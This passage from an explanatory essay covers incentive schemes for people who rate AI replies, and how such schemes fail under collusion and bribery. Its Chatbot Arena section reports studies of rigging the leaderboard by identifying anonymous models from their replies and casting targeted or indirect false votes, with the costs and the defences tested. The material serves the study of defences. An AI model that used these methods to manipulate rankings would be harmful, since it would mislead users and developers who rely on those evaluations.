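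new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error).

If a rater gives a reply an 80% chance of being preferred, the squared error is 0.2² = 0.04 if customers prefer it and 0.8² = 0.64 if they don't. Squared error is a proper scoring rule, like those used in peer prediction, so raters expect to keep the most weight by reporting honestly. With five raters and 100 rounds, the recommended α is about 0.12. A rater whose squared error averages 0.1 then finishes with more than ten times the weight of one whose error averages 0.3. Hao and Duan prove that the developer's total extra error, compared with following the best rater from the start, grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, so the extra error per round shrinks towards zero.

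Their simulation supports this, but it used randomly generated preferences instead of those of real raters. The method also requires knowing what customers eventually preferred, and it reduces the weight of raters whose tastes differ from the customers'. A rater with an outside stake could answer honestly for months to build up weight, then use it on the one comparison that matters to them. The model excludes this possibility because its raters have no stake in any result.

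### Charging people for their influence

*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposes charging groups, such as hospitals with different specialisms, for their influence on a language model they share. Each group reports how many members it has and submits a reward model that describes its preferences. The provider trains the shared model to maximise the groups' total benefit, minus a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

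If the groups pay nothing, they can usually gain by exaggerating. A group that likes one kind of reply a little and another kind a lot can claim that the first is worthless to it, which pushes the training towards the second. Sun and colleagues would therefore charge each group for the loss it causes the others:

charge = others' benefit if the provider trains without the group − others' benefit from the actual model.

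Both amounts include the penalty for changing the original model. A group's own benefit minus this charge equals the total benefit to everyone minus an amount that the group's report can't affect. The group therefore does best if the provider maximises the true total, which an honest report lets it do.

The provider must train one extra model for each group to calculate the charges exactly. Sun and colleagues suggest reusing versions saved from the main training run or stopping the extra runs early, although either shortcut weakens some of the scheme's guarantees. They tested the charges on the language model Llama-2-7B, with one group that wanted harmless replies and another that wanted humorous ones. A group could get a model it liked better by overstating its size or exaggerating its preferences, but in every case the charge outweighed the gain. The test covered only these two kinds of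 false report, and the provider chose from a limited set of ready-made models instead of training new ones.

The guarantee covers groups that act alone, but groups that act together can avoid the charges. Suppose two small groups each value a humorous model at 3, and a third group values a harmless one at 8. If everyone is honest, the provider trains a harmless model, because 8 is more than the small groups' combined 6. But if both small groups claim to value humour at 9, the provider trains a humorous model. Neither owes anything, because the other's claim of 9 is enough to beat 8 on its own.

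Such charges suit a provider that wants to serve the groups and is willing to let them pay for influence. They are less useful for finding out what people think of a reply, because a rival developer that wanted a bad rating strongly enough could honestly report that preference, pay the charge and get the rating.

### False votes on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, also known as LMArena, ranks language models by public vote. A visitor types a request, sees replies from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site uses a Bradley-Terry model to turn the votes into a ranking. A high rank is good publicity, so developers have an outside stake in the result. Studies of the site describe no payment to voters. The site therefore doesn't reward voters for matching one another, but they also have no fee to lose if they vote dishonestly.

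*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), by researchers at Google and several universities, found that hiding models' names from voters gives little protection. With well-chosen requests, a simple program could detect from the words in a reply whether a particular model had written it, with over 95% accuracy for most models. The researchers then simulated an attacker who voted only when the program identified the target model, and added these votes to about 1.7 million real ones. Moving a model from fifth place to first took 3,127 votes, while moving one from 129th to 125th took 381. Moving a model one place within the top five took between 163 and 3,125 votes.

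The attacker's main difficulty was waiting for the target to appear, so casting the 3,127 votes took about 206,000 requests. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, wasted fewer requests by voting on other pairs too. If the target is just below model B, a vote for model C over B lowers B's score and may lift the target above it. With 20,000 false votes, the target rose by about 10 places on average, compared with 4 when the attacker voted only on pairs that included it. It still rose by 5 or 6 places in a simulation where it never appeared.

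Those figures assume that the attacker knows which model wrote every reply. In a more realistic simulation with 25 models, a program had to identify them, and the average gain was three to five places.

*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) used a smaller set of about 100,000 votes on 55 models. Fewer than 2,000 false votes could raise many of the models by two or three places, and 10,000 could raise some by up to 20. The number of false votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of votes already cast, so leaderboards with fewer votes are easier to manipulate.

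Someone can raise a model's ranking without casting dishonest votes, by asking questions in a language the model handles well and voting for whichever reply is better. Extra votes on Hungarian questions raised one model from 33rd place to 18th. A developer can also submit copies of another company's model that its own model beats more often than rival models do. Adding ten such copies raised some models by up to 15 places.

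The studies tested several defences:

- **Making each vote more expensive.** Without any protection, the attack would cost about $440, the price of building the program that recognises the target. If the Arena rejected repeated requests, the attacker would have to prepare a new one each time, at about $2.20. The 206,000 requests would then cost about $450,000. A developer promoting its own model might avoid most of this by hiding a watermark in its replies.
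- **Looking for unusual voters.** A statistical test could identify attackers who voted at random on pairs without the target, but not those who followed the public ranking on those pairs. The Arena could catch these too by publishing a slightly altered ranking and looking for people who follow its errors. But the larger the alterations, the less useful the ranking is to everyone else.
- **Discarding surprising votes.** Min and colleagues ignored votes against any model that past results gave more than a 70% chance of winning. The attacker's target still rose by six or seven places. This filter also removes honest votes for a weaker model that happened to give the better reply.
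- **Changing the weights.** Fleisig and colleagues gave more weight to wins by strong models. This reduced the largest gain from submitting copies from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose slightly. To counter voters who concentrate on one language, they suggest grouping similar requests and giving each group equal weight.

The Arena already had bot detection and other protections, and when the first of these studies appeared, its operators knew of no attempt to manipulate the ranking.

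Close rankings can change even without an attack. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found that deleting two of about 57,000 Arena votes changed which model came first. The top two models were therefore practically tied, but the finding doesn't show that any two voters could have changed the result, because the researchers searched for the most influential votes after the poll. Rankings from MT-bench, which uses expert raters and carefully written questions, were notably more stable.

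Organisers of paid polls have more control than the Arena because they can write the requests, decide who rates which reply and require an answer every time. But raters may still recognise a developer's style, and comparing only two models makes this easier because the target appears in every pair. Organisers who use a Bradley-Terry model should publish how far apart the scores are, since a few false votes can reverse a narrow lead.

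### Votes that pay people for joining the majority

UMA, a blockchain service, pays voters in a way that closely resembles peer-based payment. It settles disputed claims about real events, including disputes on Polymarket, where people bet on such events. According to *DVM 2.0*, holders of UMA's tokens vote in secret and reveal their votes afterwards. UMA treats the majority's answer as correct. Voters deposit their tokens, and anyone who votes for another answer or misses a vote loses 0.1% of the deposit. OpenZeppelin (2022), which audited the system, explains that these penalties go to the voters in the majority.

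The penalty is small compared with what a voter might have at stake. Someone who has deposited $10,000 of tokens risks $10 on each vote. If they also have a $5,000 bet on the outcome, a false vote is worthwhile when it has more than a 1 in 500 chance of changing the result. If the false answer wins, the honest voters pay the penalty instead.

UMA relies mainly on the price of its tokens to deter manipulation. Voting power depends on how many tokens a voter holds, so opening extra accounts doesn't help. UMA aims to keep the cost of buying 51% of the tokens above the profit anyone could make from a false result. But UMA's *Known issues* concedes that this protection may fail if an attacker can bribe token holders for much less than their tokens would cost.

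UMA calls this danger a variation on the "P + epsilon attack", which Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, had described earlier. P is the normal reward for voting with the majority, and epsilon is a small extra amount. A briber promises P plus epsilon to anyone who votes for the false answer, but only if that answer loses.

Suppose a reply poll pays $1 to everyone who gives the majority answer, and most raters like the reply. A briber who wants a "no" result promises $1.10 to anyone who says "no" and ends up in the minority.

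| Rater's answer | If the majority says "yes" | If the majority says "no" |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | $1.00 from the organiser | Nothing |
| "No" | $1.10 from the briber | $1.00 from the organiser |

Saying "no" now pays each rater more, whatever the others do. If all the raters see this and say "no", they are in the majority, so the organiser pays them and the briber owes nothing. The briber still takes a risk because some raters may refuse. With nine raters, the worst case is four saying "no" and five saying "yes", which would cost the briber $4.40.

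The cheapest peer-prediction payments for the reply poll are 70 cents for matching on "yes" and $1.30 for matching on "no", and they have the same weakness. A briber can make "no" the better answer in every case by promising 71 cents to anyone who says "no" and fails to match. If everyone accepts, all the answers match and the briber again pays nothing.

Checks against trusted judgements don't have this weakness. With 5% of answers checked and a $5 bonus, a rater who is right 90% of the time gives up about 20 cents in expected bonuses by answering falsely. The briber would have to cover that loss for every rater, even if the bribe worked. Wüthrich and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about their flood experts, whom the city pays according to whether the flood happens. A briber can't change that outcome, so the city can make bribery cost more than it is worth if its budget is large enough.

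A bribe also works only if raters trust the briber to pay and the briber can check how they answered. On a blockchain, a program can hold the money and pay it out automatically. The organiser of an ordinary poll can make checking harder by not giving raters a record of their answers, although raters could still take screenshots.

UMA used to settle disputes by simple majority, but it has since raised the level of agreement it requires. According to the Polymarket Guide, a vote that falls short goes to another round, up to four times. The nine-rater poll could similarly accept an answer only if at least six raters give it.

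| Result | All nine honest | Two always say "no" |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 48% | 16% |
| "No" | 10% | 29% |
| Undecided | 42% | 55% |

With a simple majority, the two colluders would get a "no" result 58% of the time. The higher threshold halves that to 29%, but the organiser has to ask new raters about roughly half of the replies. The higher threshold also offers little protection against a conditional bribe, which can make all the raters agree.

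UMA's voters mostly vote on events that outsiders can check, so a false result is likely to attract attention and reduce the value of the voters' tokens. But if a poll wrongly finds that a chatbot's reply is unacceptable, there may be no evidence outside the poll to contradict it.

### Requiring agreement between opposing groups

The social network X uses a different counting rule for Community Notes, which are short comments that users add to misleading posts. Other users rate whether a note is helpful, and X shows it only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. The raters are volunteers, so they aren't paid for matching one another.

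Stanford gives the equation behind this rule. In slightly simplified notation, it is

rating = μ + α + β + p × q + random error.

Here μ is the general level of ratings, α measures how generous the rater is, and β measures how good the note is. The number p represents the rater's political position, and q the note's political slant. If p and q have the same sign, the rater tends to like the note because it suits their side. X estimates all these numbers from the ratings and accepts a note if β is high enough.

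Suppose 80 of 100 raters are on the left and 20 are on the right. Everyone on the left likes the first note and nobody on the right does, while 70% of each side likes the second note. The first note wins on a simple average, 80% to 70%. The model in effect gives the two sides equal weight here, so the first note scores 50% and the second 70%.

A group that organises on only one side therefore gains little, because the model attributes its enthusiasm to political slant. But people who infiltrate the smaller side have more influence than they would under a simple average. If 5 of the 20 raters on the right secretly support the first note, its simple average rises by 5 percentage points, but its balanced score rises by 12.5 points. To be counted as being on the right, they would first have to rate many other notes the way people on the right do. The equation alone doesn't show how often anyone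 manages this, or how well X detects it.

A developer could use the same rule for AI replies if its raters disagreed in a consistent way, for example if some regularly preferred cautious replies and others preferred direct ones. The developer would need many ratings from each person to estimate their position, so the rule wouldn't work with new raters who judge only a few replies. Unlike the reply poll, the rule also wouldn't estimate how many people approve of a reply. It could rank a reply that 70% of people find acceptable above one that 80% do, which may be right for choosing how a chatbot should behave towards everyone.
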